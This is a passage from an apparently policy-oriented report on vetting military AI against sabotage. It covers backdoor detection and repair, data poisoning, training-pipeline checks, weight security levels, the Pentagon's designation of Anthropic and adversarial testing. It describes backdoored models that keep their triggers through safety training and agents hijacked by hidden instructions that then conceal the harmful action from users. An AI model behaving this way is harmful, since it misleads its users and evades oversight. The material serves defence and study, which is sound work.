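| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

These scores are good but don't transfer well. The simple weight analysis was nearly perfect on one set of object detectors and close to guessing on the next. Teams tuned their methods to each round, and many detectors were sensitive to details such as how fast the examined model had learned. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than using one team's alone, which matters for any ministry that plans to buy a single product.

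The perfect score on language models should be interpreted with particular caution, because each backdoor in the test linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. One successful detector, BAIT, tried to reconstruct the planted response, which is possible when there is one particular sentence to find. This would be much harder if the backdoor made the model's advice slightly worse whenever a certain country came up. The test set also had only 12 models, though luck is an unlikely explanation, since a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of separating the six clean models from the six backdoored ones.

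Less reliable backdoors were also harder to detect. The programme's testers took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on 12 more language models, whose triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector was roughly as accurate as random guessing. An attacker may not need a reliable trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a trigger that worked only one time in twelve would still have been enough.

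False alarms were also a constant problem. A clean model can develop weaknesses that look like a backdoor to a detector, such as associating cows so strongly with grass that a green background misleads it. In most rounds, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models set off false alarms in at least half of the teams' best detectors. Models specially trained to resist manipulation were sometimes more likely to set off an alarm, which is a difficulty for an army that wants robust models.

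Reese and colleagues conclude that detection is feasible but that large language models remain an unsolved "security crisis", because these models accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They recommend several layers of defence and dedicated teams to test models before use. Their caution is reasonable for a buyer despite the detectors' high scores, because the attacker won't supply labelled examples.

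### Cleaning and repair

Discarding a suspect model is expensive, so the later TrojAI rounds also tested repairs. Some methods change the model's weights, and others clean or reject suspicious inputs as it runs. Each method requires the defender to already have certain resources or information.

| Method | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | Flags training images that contain a patch | A small clean sample of similar images, and a patch of roughly the expected size |
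| PAD | Locates patches in images | A patch that looks out of place in the scene; it needs no clean sample |
| Blurring | Smooths each image before the model sees it | A trigger that consists of fine detail |
| SEAM | Retrains the model on random labels so that it forgets, then teaches it the real task again | A small set of clean, correctly labelled examples |
| PSMA | Corrects the model's internal signals when an input looks suspicious | Clean reference images, and many models with known backdoors to learn from |
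| Tele-LoRA | Predicts a small change to a language model's weights that suppresses the backdoor | Clean sentences, and language models with known backdoors |

The defender doesn't know in advance which data are clean, so someone has to check the trusted sample, but it can be small. AutoDetect needed only 99 images from MilCivVeh, which a person can check in an afternoon. The check is necessary because, if 1 per cent of a collection is poisoned, a random sample of 99 images contains at least one poisoned image with probability 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63 per cent. Checking works well for a visible patch and less well for a wrong label on a blurred thermal image, where even an expert may not know the right answer.

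The sample should also resemble the data the model will process in use. In one test of PSMA on image classifiers, triggers still worked 18 per cent of the time when the reference images came from the same kind of data, and 29 per cent when they came from elsewhere. In the main contest, PSMA cut the triggers' success rate to 7 per cent and left accuracy on clean images at 96 per cent or more. Simply removing suspicious weights left the success rate at 24 per cent and reduced the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51 per cent. An army therefore shouldn't "clean" every model as a precaution.

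Ordinary safety training cannot replace these methods. Reese and colleagues review an experiment called Sleeper Agents, in which safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. Training the models to resist hostile inputs sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoor behaviour harder to detect. No current method can guarantee that a backdoor has been removed.

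### Has anyone done this in earnest?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a hidden trigger in a military model. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors can miss weak or unusual backdoors.

Cruder attacks have happened. People have uploaded model files containing malicious code to public repositories, and spammers have tried to corrupt Gmail's filter by gradually shifting what it counts as spam. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by altering code. None of these attacks involved a trigger, but they show that both outsiders and insiders will tamper with AI. The final report mentions blackouts and battlefield deaths only as warnings about what could happen.

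The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence about states than about criminals. Criminals want to profit now, but a state with a backdoor in a rival's targeting software would have strong reason to leave it unused until a war, since using it once might reveal it. The lack of known cases in peacetime is therefore roughly what one would expect whether or not any state has succeeded in planting a backdoor.

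On this evidence, decoys and deliberately wrong labels are the most likely threats to military image models, because they are cheap and need no knowledge of how the model learns. A precise backdoor in a classified image collection seems much less likely, because it would probably take an insider with control over many labels. Poisoning the web text behind a base model is between the two in likelihood. The attacker can't choose the developer's training methods or test the attack on the real model, but Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded under those conditions and worked better on larger models.

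### Are closed military datasets safe?

A defence official might object that this applies only to data from the open internet, because classified data sits in an enclave where cleared people handle it and no outsider can insert 250 documents.

A closed collection keeps out anonymous contributors, and a smaller collection is easier to inspect. An isolated network would also stop the attack that Hu and colleagues planted, because the agent could not reach the attacker's server. But isolation would not stop a backdoor that deletes files or drops a warning from a summary, because neither action needs an outside connection.

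The larger difficulty is that the model was first trained outside the enclave. Any backdoor from the base model's web text comes in with the weights, and clean training afterwards may not remove it. The attacker doesn't have to bring a trigger into the enclave either, because ordinary text already there can serve as one. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the triggers were file paths from the victim's own machine. A military equivalent could be the name of an air base in a folder title.

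Classified data may already contain misleading information, such as pictures of decoys or reports from a double agent. Secrecy can make errors harder to catch, because compartmentalisation limits how many people can see a record and recognise that it is wrong.

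## How can a training pipeline be vetted from source to finished model?

No test reliably finds a backdoor in a finished model, so a military buyer also needs evidence of how its supplier built the model. Vetting a training pipeline means checking each step between the raw data and the finished weights, and keeping records that let someone trace a later fault to a particular file or person.

The Air Force model trained on maintenance logs, satellite images and an informant's reports would pass through nine stages. No public rule assigns every check to a particular office, but a sensible division would look like this.

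| Stage | What is checked, and by whom | Record | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source approval | An analyst who knows the source confirms where the data came from | Signed approval and a hash of each file | A genuine photograph shows a decoy |
| Labelling | A second labeller repeats a sample | Each label, signed by the person who chose it | Both labellers make the same mistake |
| Transfer into the enclave | Software screens the data, and security staff examine what it flags | Transfer log | New kinds of poisoning pass the screen |
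| Storage | Software compares the files with a ledger before each run | Ledger of every change | An authorised person signs a false change |
| Choice of base model | The buying office examines the company's assurances | Bill of materials | The company doesn't know that its web text was poisoned |
| Training | Two engineers approve the run, and the chips report what code they are running | Signed code, checkpoints and logs | Approved code trains on bad data |
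| Evaluation | A team outside the project tests the model | Results tied to one exact file of weights | No test happens to contain the trigger |
| Signing | Two officials approve the tested file | Digital signature | A thief obtains the signing keys |
| Release | The receiving unit's equipment checks the signature | Register of copies | A unit without a connection keeps using a withdrawn model |

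### Source approval

Most of these records rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long, and changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different number. To create a digital signature, the signer combines the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

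The NSA and its partners issued the main official guidance on using these tools for AI data in May 2025. The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the revised version.

Hashes work well against an attacker who buys expired domain names to replace the pictures in a public image collection. According to the guidance, an effective attack often costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for a collection called COYO-700M. If the curators published a hash of every picture when they compiled the collection, downloading software can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash.

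But a hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody computed the hash. A satellite photograph of a dummy missile launcher can have a matching hash and a valid signature and still teach the model something false. The guidance also says that content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, do not establish whether the content is true. Approving a source therefore takes someone who knows the subject well enough to ask, for example, whether the enemy knew when the satellite would pass overhead.

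### Labelling

Suppose each of the contractor's labellers marks 5,000 images, and two honest labellers normally disagree on 2 per cent of them. If a second person relabels a random 500, the expected number of disagreements is 10. A saboteur who mislabels 100 launchers raises that number to about 20, more than three standard deviations above normal. A saboteur who mislabels only 20 raises it to about 12, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The contractor can make small-scale sabotage easier to detect by having two people label every image of the rarest and most important objects.

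If a labeller turns out to have worked for a foreign intelligence service, signed labels also let staff find everything that person marked and every model trained on it. When an outside firm does the labelling, the buyer has to vet the firm too. *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist from the US research organisation RAND, recommends rigorously vetting data vendors and checking the model's outputs against trusted sources for signs of poisoning.

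### Transfer into the enclave

Classified networks often receive outside data through a one-way device called a data diode. In a common design, a light source on the open side sends data down an optical fibre to a sensor on the secret side. The secret side has no light source, so no data can travel back down that fibre, whatever software an attacker has installed.

The receiver can't ask for a damaged file again through a one-way data diode, so the sender usually adds redundant data for repairing errors, and the receiver checks each file's hash. The diode protects very well against leaks through that connection but not against sabotage, because poisoned data travel in the permitted direction.

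The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force, requires a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. All outside data wait there while software screens them for poisoning and other hostile content. Staff quarantine anything suspicious, and people then review all or a sample of it. Training data should face stricter thresholds than less risky material.

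According to the draft, even the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. The screening software may be a target too, since an attacker can write text intended to mislead a language model that reviews it. The draft's detailed controls require human review only for data that the software has flagged or could not process, so a poisoned record that the software passes may never reach a person. Having people also review a random sample of the data that passed would be an improvement for little extra work, although it would rarely catch an attack that used only a few records.

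### Storage and the "golden record"

Once the data are inside, the main danger is an authorised person who changes them. The add-only ledger that the NSA recommends makes such changes visible. A common way to build one is to include the previous hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash after entry n. If an insider alters entry 500 in the ledger for the Air Force's 243,000 records, every later hash changes, and the last one no longer matches the copy that an independent office holds. The insider can still add a new false entry, but has to sign it.

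Under the guidance, even a permanently cropped or resized image goes into the database as a new entry. Software should check the database's certificate each time a training run opens it. If the check fails, staff should abort the run and audit the whole database. The delay is expensive when a thousand chips are idle, so a project manager under pressure will want to treat the failure as a technical glitch. Someone else should therefore decide whether to resume the run.

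Darek Kitlinski, technology chief of the Air Force's personnel directorate, told a conference in Baltimore that the service was creating a "golden record", a central store of clean training data protected separately from its other data. GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development* quotes him as saying that models from any silo could run on this store, and that the service would monitor it for poisoning and other changes.

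A central store is easier to guard than forty departmental copies, and staff can correct a mistake once for everybody. But any mistake they miss spreads to every model. The Air Force could reduce this risk by keeping older versions of the data and comparing models trained before and after a large change. Kitlinski's description comes from the personnel side of the service, so it isn't evidence that satellite images or intelligence reports have a golden record.

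Strict storage rules also fail if people avoid the approved system. At the same event, Captain Daniel Rogers of the US Coast Guard said that members had uploaded "terabytes" of data to the commercial version of ChatGPT because the service could not give them a tool of its own. A slow approval process can also lead a training team with a deadline to use unapproved systems.

### The base model

The contractor can trace its 40,000 images, but not the trillions of words used to train the base model. The NSA guidance advises buyers to seek assurances about the developer's data and sources, and to consider requiring formal certification that a model is free from known compromised data. Such certification is of limited use because it covers only known problems, so a company that has never searched for poisoned text can honestly sign it.

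Inspection would not add much even if the company opened its files. Suppose a training collection holds 15 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, the number that was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. An inspector who could perfectly recognise a poisoned document, and who examined a random million, would have about a 1.7 per cent chance of finding even one:

1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 15,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.017

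Searching for a particular phrase across the whole collection is easy for a computer, but the inspector would need to know the phrase.

A bill of materials for AI is more achievable. It lists the parts of a system, such as the base model, datasets and software libraries, with each part's version, supplier and hash. If researchers later discover that somebody tampered with a popular dataset, the Air Force can search its lists and find the affected models in minutes. The list can't show that a part is safe. It is also only as complete as the supplier makes it, so the contract should require subcontractors to declare what they used. For a model trained on informants' reports, the full list would be classified because the dataset names alone could reveal which sources exist.

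The buyer can also use more than one supplier. Emil Michael told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake, Vincent reports. Michael's argument was mainly about performance, but having several suppliers also helps with integrity, because staff can put an important question to two unrelated models and investigate when the answers differ. Models that learned from the same poisoned web pages may still agree on a wrong answer.

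### The training run

An attacker who controls the training program can compromise the model without poisoning the data. The SL5 draft allows only tested and signed code to run where it has direct access to the most sensitive weights, and bans interactive coding there. RAND's checklist limits who may start or change a training run, and recommends keeping log backups that nobody can alter.

Engineers use SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, to grade evidence about how a program was built. At the first build level, the program has a record of how it was built. At the second, a hosted service produces and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing keys away from the people whose code it builds.

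The same scheme could cover training, with the datasets and base model as inputs and the weights as the product. Its third level would make it hard for the contractor's engineer to forge the record of a training run. The scheme does not grade the inputs, so a run on poisoned images could reach the highest level.

Two-person control means that a sensitive action needs approval from two authorised people. It protects better against collusion if the system picks the second person at random. Suppose two of the contractor's 50 engineers work for a foreign service. If one of them proposes a change and may choose the approver, the other will approve it every time. If the system chooses at random among the other 49 engineers, the accomplice gets the request about 2 per cent of the time, and otherwise an honest colleague sees the change. The general NIST control on which the draft builds suggests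 rotating these duties to reduce collusion. Neither random selection nor rotation helps if the second person approves changes without reading the code.

### Hardware that reports what it runs

A modern AI chip can provide evidence about its own software through a process called attestation. As the chip starts, it hashes each program before running it and adds the result to a running total:

m ← H(m, next program)

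The chip then signs m with a secret key stored in its hardware. The data's owner compares m with the expected value and sends the data only if the two match. The Air Force could use this check to withhold its satellite images from a data centre whose chips had started with altered software.

The SL5 draft, which the task force wrote in March 2026, lists several gaps in the hardware then on sale. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the server's main processor rather than on the AI chip itself. An attacker who compromises that area may also defeat the chip's protections.

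Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks. Guards and locked doors provide some protection, but they don't stop a technician who is allowed in to repair the servers. The draft would have two authorised people present at all times in areas that process protected models.

Approved programs that are harmless alone can also do harm in combination. For example, one might copy weights into temporary memory and another might send the contents of that memory to a log. The chip would still accurately report that it ran only approved code. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by checking the sequence of tasks and by keeping the main processor out of the components that everyone has to trust. Engineers could instead restrict chips to fixed bundles of operations that they have checked together.

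An army can't add these features to chips it already owns, because designers must include them years before production, but it can at least test a sample of each delivery. The draft recommends confirming that the server cannot read the chip's protected memory, that attestations are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned code.

### Can anyone prove what a model was trained on?

Attestation verifies the training program, but a buyer would also want proof of the data used. Researchers have proposed schemes, known as proof of learning or proof of training data, in which the developer saves checkpoints during training and commits to the exact records used between them. An inspector then picks some segments at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

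If the developer falsified a fraction f of the segments and the inspector repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

An inspector who repeats 50 of 1,000 training segments would have a more than 99 per cent chance of catching a developer who falsified 100 segments, but only a 5 per cent chance of catching one who falsified only one. A few hundred poisoned documents might fit into a single segment. Repeating 50 segments also takes 5 per cent of the original training computation, which is expensive for a leading model.

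Rounding varies slightly between runs on chips that work in parallel, so the inspector has to accept small differences, and an attacker can try to hide a change within that allowance. Other researchers have forged the evidence in early versions of these schemes. Membership inference is no substitute, because it can suggest that a model trained on a certain record but cannot show that it trained on nothing else.

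The Air Force can largely avoid the problem in the fine-tuning stages by running the training in its own enclave and keeping its own logs. The base model is harder to vet, and no one seems to have publicly demonstrated a complete proof of training data for a model as large as those the Pentagon is buying.

### Evaluation, signing and release

The team that evaluates the model should keep its test data where the training team can't access it, and should record the hash of the exact weights it tested. The hash matters because engineers often alter a model after testing. To fit a vehicle recogniser onto a drone, for example, they may compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits. The compressed file has a different hash and may behave differently, so the team should test it again before anyone signs it. The NSA guidance also calls for fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback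 enters a model.

To link the evidence to the finished model, an official signs the hash of the tested weights together with the bill of materials and the test report. The drone loads only weights with a valid signature. Splitting the signing key between two people prevents one thief or one dishonest official from approving a sabotaged model.

Withdrawing approval is harder than giving it, because a drone operating without a connection can't receive notice that headquarters has cancelled a signature. The Air Force could make signatures expire after, say, 60 days, but a unit cut off for longer might be unable to use its drones when it needs them most, so commanders would probably insist on an override.

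Signatures may also have to remain secure for as long as a weapon is in service. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. If those discoveries break any widely used signature method, an enemy could forge the Air Force's signature on a sabotaged model. The 2025 guidance already recommended signature standards designed to resist quantum computers, and eight large technology companies have now urged organisations to adopt such methods quickly. Equipment that accepts only one signature method would be expensive to update, so the ability to change methods belongs in the original contract.

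### RAND's five security levels

All these checks start once a base model reaches the government, but its developer may have held it for months by then. RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting the weights of advanced models. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
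|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs and multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Tightly controlled software for reaching the weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on the rate of output; SLSA Level 3 for all software; four layers |
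| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equivalent to that for top secret compartments; eight layers |

More layers give more protection if they are independent. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer will get through two layers 25 per cent of the time and eight layers only 0.4 per cent of the time. This calculation does not hold if a single administrator can switch off all eight.

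Nobody is publicly known to meet SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that achieving it was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Nevo, the study's lead author, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the most capable states, and that building such facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The task force behind the SL5 draft hopes to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029.

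Leading companies are well short of it. Faisal's article summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, in which two people familiar with security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic said that its current safeguards do not cover state attackers with previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that standard.

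The experts RAND consulted disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people can safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. An official should therefore read "SL4" in a supplier's proposal as a description of precautions, not a measured rate of success.

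The levels are also an imperfect guide to sabotage, because RAND studied only theft of the weights, not tampering. The two risks overlap, since an intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to replace them. But a company could fully secure its weights against theft and still train the model on poisoned web pages.

A small vehicle recogniser is easier to protect than a leading language model. It does not need a huge data centre or thousands of simultaneous users, so an army could train it in an existing secret facility. The Air Force's advisory model can get the same protection during fine-tuning, but its base weights will first have been stored at a company that may be at SL3.

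### Engineers, owners and subcontractors

Company engineers who handle the classified reports need clearances. The people who built the base model may never have seen classified material, so they aren't required to have clearances, even though they are better placed than anyone to plant a backdoor. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act could extend security requirements to them, depending on how the Pentagon writes its supplier framework.

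The SL5 draft proposes a private vetting system modelled on government security clearances, with five levels of sensitivity. Staff would fill in a form based on the government's background questionnaire, and those in the most sensitive posts would also face interviews, closer monitoring and a new check every 13 months. The draft acknowledges that private vetting is inherently limited, because companies can use only sources they can lawfully access.

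Nevo suggests that federal agencies develop screening for AI staff, perhaps with changes to employment law, and cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. Such screening seems justified for the few people who can change a model's weights or training code on their own. Screening every researcher would be harder to defend, because AI companies recruit worldwide and would lose people they need.

Security clearance is weak protection against someone who changes sides later, so long-lasting access records are also needed. RAND's checklist recommends keeping camera footage and logs of access to computing facilities for 90 days. That may be enough to investigate a theft that staff notice quickly, but a backdoor can go unused for years. For training runs that produce military models, the Air Force should keep the access logs for as long as the model is in use.

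RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to know-how, and notes that an engineer can reveal some of it in a brief conversation. Two-person control over files does not prevent this kind of disclosure.

Checks on foreign ownership look for investors or parent companies through which another state could put pressure on a supplier. They work reasonably well for the main contractor but can miss a domestic firm that sends its labelling abroad, or a software library maintained by a few volunteers. The SL5 draft would therefore pass security requirements down to subcontractors and examine their suppliers. In one reported case, in April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given to a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article.

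### The Anthropic designation

The Pentagon's best-known action against an AI supplier arose from a dispute over usage terms, not tampering. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, and Anthropic refused it on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

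The Pentagon argues that defence software must be available for every lawful purpose and that a supplier should not restrict military operations. Anthropic argues that the law does not let the government treat a contractor as a security risk without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It says the ruling against it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

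Vetting the pipeline could not settle this disagreement, because a company can deliver a clean model under restrictive terms and a saboteur would accept any terms. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., did connect the two issues. The majority wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work that the Pentagon considers authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Keeping signed weights in a government enclave would prevent secret changes to a model already delivered, but the same fear would apply to each new version.

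The courts have split over the two designations. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California found the parallel designation, made under a different law, to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation two to one, which lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

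## What would continuous adversarial testing before fielding consist of?

A military buyer needs adversarial testing as well as a record of how engineers built a model, because even a complete record does not show what the model will do when someone tries to deceive it. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or programs try to make the system leak, fail or misbehave before an enemy does. A test campaign is a planned series of these attacks on one exact version of a system. Before it starts, the buyer should write down what the system is for and which results would stop its release.

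### What the testers would attack

A full campaign would have five layers, because a model can pass one kind of test and fail another.

In leakage tests, testers try to recover listed secrets, first through the ordinary chat window and then with access to the weights. For image models, Shumaker and colleagues' inversion pipeline sorts models into risk bands, which could serve as a threshold. It also helps to plant invented secrets in the training data, such as the name of an informant who does not exist, and to repeat some of them many times. If the testers can't recover even the most repeated one, their methods may be too weak for a failure to recover the real names to be much evidence that those names are safe.

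The next layer of testing covers hostile input to language models. A user may try to get the model to break its rules, or an outsider may hide instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads. The second attack is called indirect prompt injection. Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to it because their opponents wrote much of the material they collect, including intercepted messages.

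Testers can try to deceive an image model by altering image files, which is cheap and allows thousands of trials. They also need to put painted panels, netting and decoys in front of a real camera, since a change that works on a file may fail in fog or from another angle.

To search for backdoors, testers run detectors like those from the TrojAI programme on the model's weights. They should also plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and check that their tools find it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force, suggests a similar check for software that monitors a model.

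The last layer is an exercise in which the system's future users do their real jobs with it while testers attack it. If an attack makes the Air Force's planning model give bad advice 10 per cent of the time, and planners reject four-fifths of that advice, planners accept bad advice 2 per cent of the time. Testers can find out how often planners reject bad advice only by running such an exercise.

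Problems in one layer can change the results in another. Wang and Luan cite research in which poisoned training data made models more vulnerable to membership inference. Testers who find poisoned records should therefore repeat the leakage tests, even if the model has already passed them.

### When to test again

Continuous testing need not mean attacking a model around the clock. A more practical meaning is that certain changes automatically trigger new tests.

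| Change | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | A supplier updates the base model, or engineers compress a recogniser to fit a drone | All five layers |
| New data | An agency adds a library of reports for retrieval | Leakage and hostile inputs |
| New tools or instructions | An assistant that could only read files can now send messages | Hostile inputs and the operator exercise |
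| New mission | A recogniser trained on desert pictures goes to the Arctic | Image deception and the operator exercise |
| New threat | An enemy captures a drone, or researchers publish a new attack | The layers that the threat affects |

Instructions are on the list because they can change a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf attributes Grok's praise of Hitler in 2025 to an update by xAI to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. A check on the hash of the weights would have missed that change. New features raise the same problem, and the Department of War plans to add more over time to its version of ChatGPT, which launched with chat, files, projects and custom assistants.

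The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, already requires testing to keep pace with a model's development and continue after fielding. It also directs testers to consider the effects of compressing a model for different equipment. These rules suit the vehicle recogniser, but the manual expressly excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature.

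Repeating the full test campaign after every change would be impractical. If a campaign takes six months and the supplier updates its model every two, the tested version will be three updates old when the campaign ends. An agency could instead run a short set of automated tests after every change and keep the full campaign for a new base model or mission. It could also refuse most updates, but it would then miss their security fixes.

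### Gates

At each gate, entry criteria keep testers from wasting time on an unfinished system, and exit criteria stop a project with a serious fault from moving on. The gates for the Air Force model might look like this.

| Gate | Needed before testing starts | Needed before the model moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of the base model | A fixed version, its hash and a bill of materials | A completed backdoor search and measured failure rates for hostile inputs |
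| End of classified training | A list of secrets to look for, and planted secrets as a check | No listed secret recovered by anyone not entitled to it |
| Limited trial | Written limits on use, and a way to switch the model off | Operators catch an agreed share of the failures |
| Fielding | Reports from every earlier gate, all on the same version | An official accepts the remaining failures in writing |
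| Change in service | A record of what changed | The repeated tests pass, or staff restore the old version |

A supplier should not be able to retake a test until a bad model passes by chance. If a bad model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. A failure should therefore stay on the record until the supplier shows what caused it and testers confirm the repair with new questions.

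### What a run of passes can prove

Testers can turn a run of successes into a statement about risk. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that a model reveals a secret in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a large organisation, because 1.7 million people each asking one question a day would get up to 170 answers that reveal a secret.

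The trials must also be independent, and in practice many are not. Thirty thousand frames of drone video sound like enough, but if they come from 20 flights, each flight supplies 1,500 nearly identical pictures. Statisticians adjust for this with

effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of frames per flight and ρ measures how alike the results within a flight are. If ρ is 0.2, the 30,000 frames are worth about 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent. More flights would help far more than more frames.

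Marking errors also weaken the result. With 30,000 trials, an agency would probably use software to decide which answers contain a leak. If the software misses one leak in five, 30,000 apparent passes support a bound on the leak rate of only 1 in 8,000.

### Why an adversary breaks the calculation

The 3/n bound applies to inputs that resemble the test questions. If testers sample the questions that analysts normally ask, the bound describes normal use, but a spy will look for questions that make the model reveal secrets. If ten in every million phrasings of a request would make the model name an informant, a random test of 30,000 phrasings has a 74 per cent chance of finding none of them, but a spy who learns from each refusal might find one in an afternoon.

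A secret trigger is harder still to find by sampling. If a backdoor responds to four specific words in a set order, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and 30,000 random ones have about three chances in a trillion of including the trigger. The testers could truthfully report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and the model could still fail every time the enemy used the trigger.

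Testers are more likely to find a trigger if they use realistic material. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, an ordinary file path worked as a trigger, so tests should include the real names of folders, bases and units on the network where the model will run. Even these tests can't rule out a trigger that nobody thought of.

### How often attacks succeed

Two large public competitions have tested leading language models, working as agents, against determined people. In the one reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break set rules. Only about 3.4 per cent of the attempts succeeded (more than 62,000), but every model broke every kind of rule at least once.

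The organisers then collected a set of effective attacks from the contest and tried them on the models again. With one attempt for each kind of rule, the models broke between 20 and 60 per cent of the rules. With ten attempts, most models broke nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that dealt only with instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The 41 scenarios covered office tools, programming and the control of a computer screen. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about an important deadline as read and then left it out of the user's summary.

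The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 per cent) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 per cent). More capable models were not reliably safer. Successes rose in line with attempts until the end, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas, although some may have reused a trick that worked.

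The difference between success rates of 0.5 and 8.5 per cent matters most when an attacker has few tries. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once about 10 per cent of the time against the best model and 83 per cent of the time against the worst. With 500 tries, the chance would be 92 per cent even against the best. An agency therefore benefits more from a resistant model if it also limits repeated attempts.

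These rates will not carry over directly to a military network. The attackers saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a foreign service often would not have. Dziemian and colleagues also switched off most of the models' step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison fair, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. But a foreign service has more time and money than a contestant. The requirement to hide the attack is realistic, so an agency can't rely on analysts to notice when a document has hijacked their assistant.

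### SABER and battlefield systems

Image and sensor models have no public contest on this scale. In March 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a programme to build a red team for battlefield AI. DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, describes the security risks of such systems as "largely unknown". *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by the Army officer in charge, sets out a two-year plan with two nine-month exercises.

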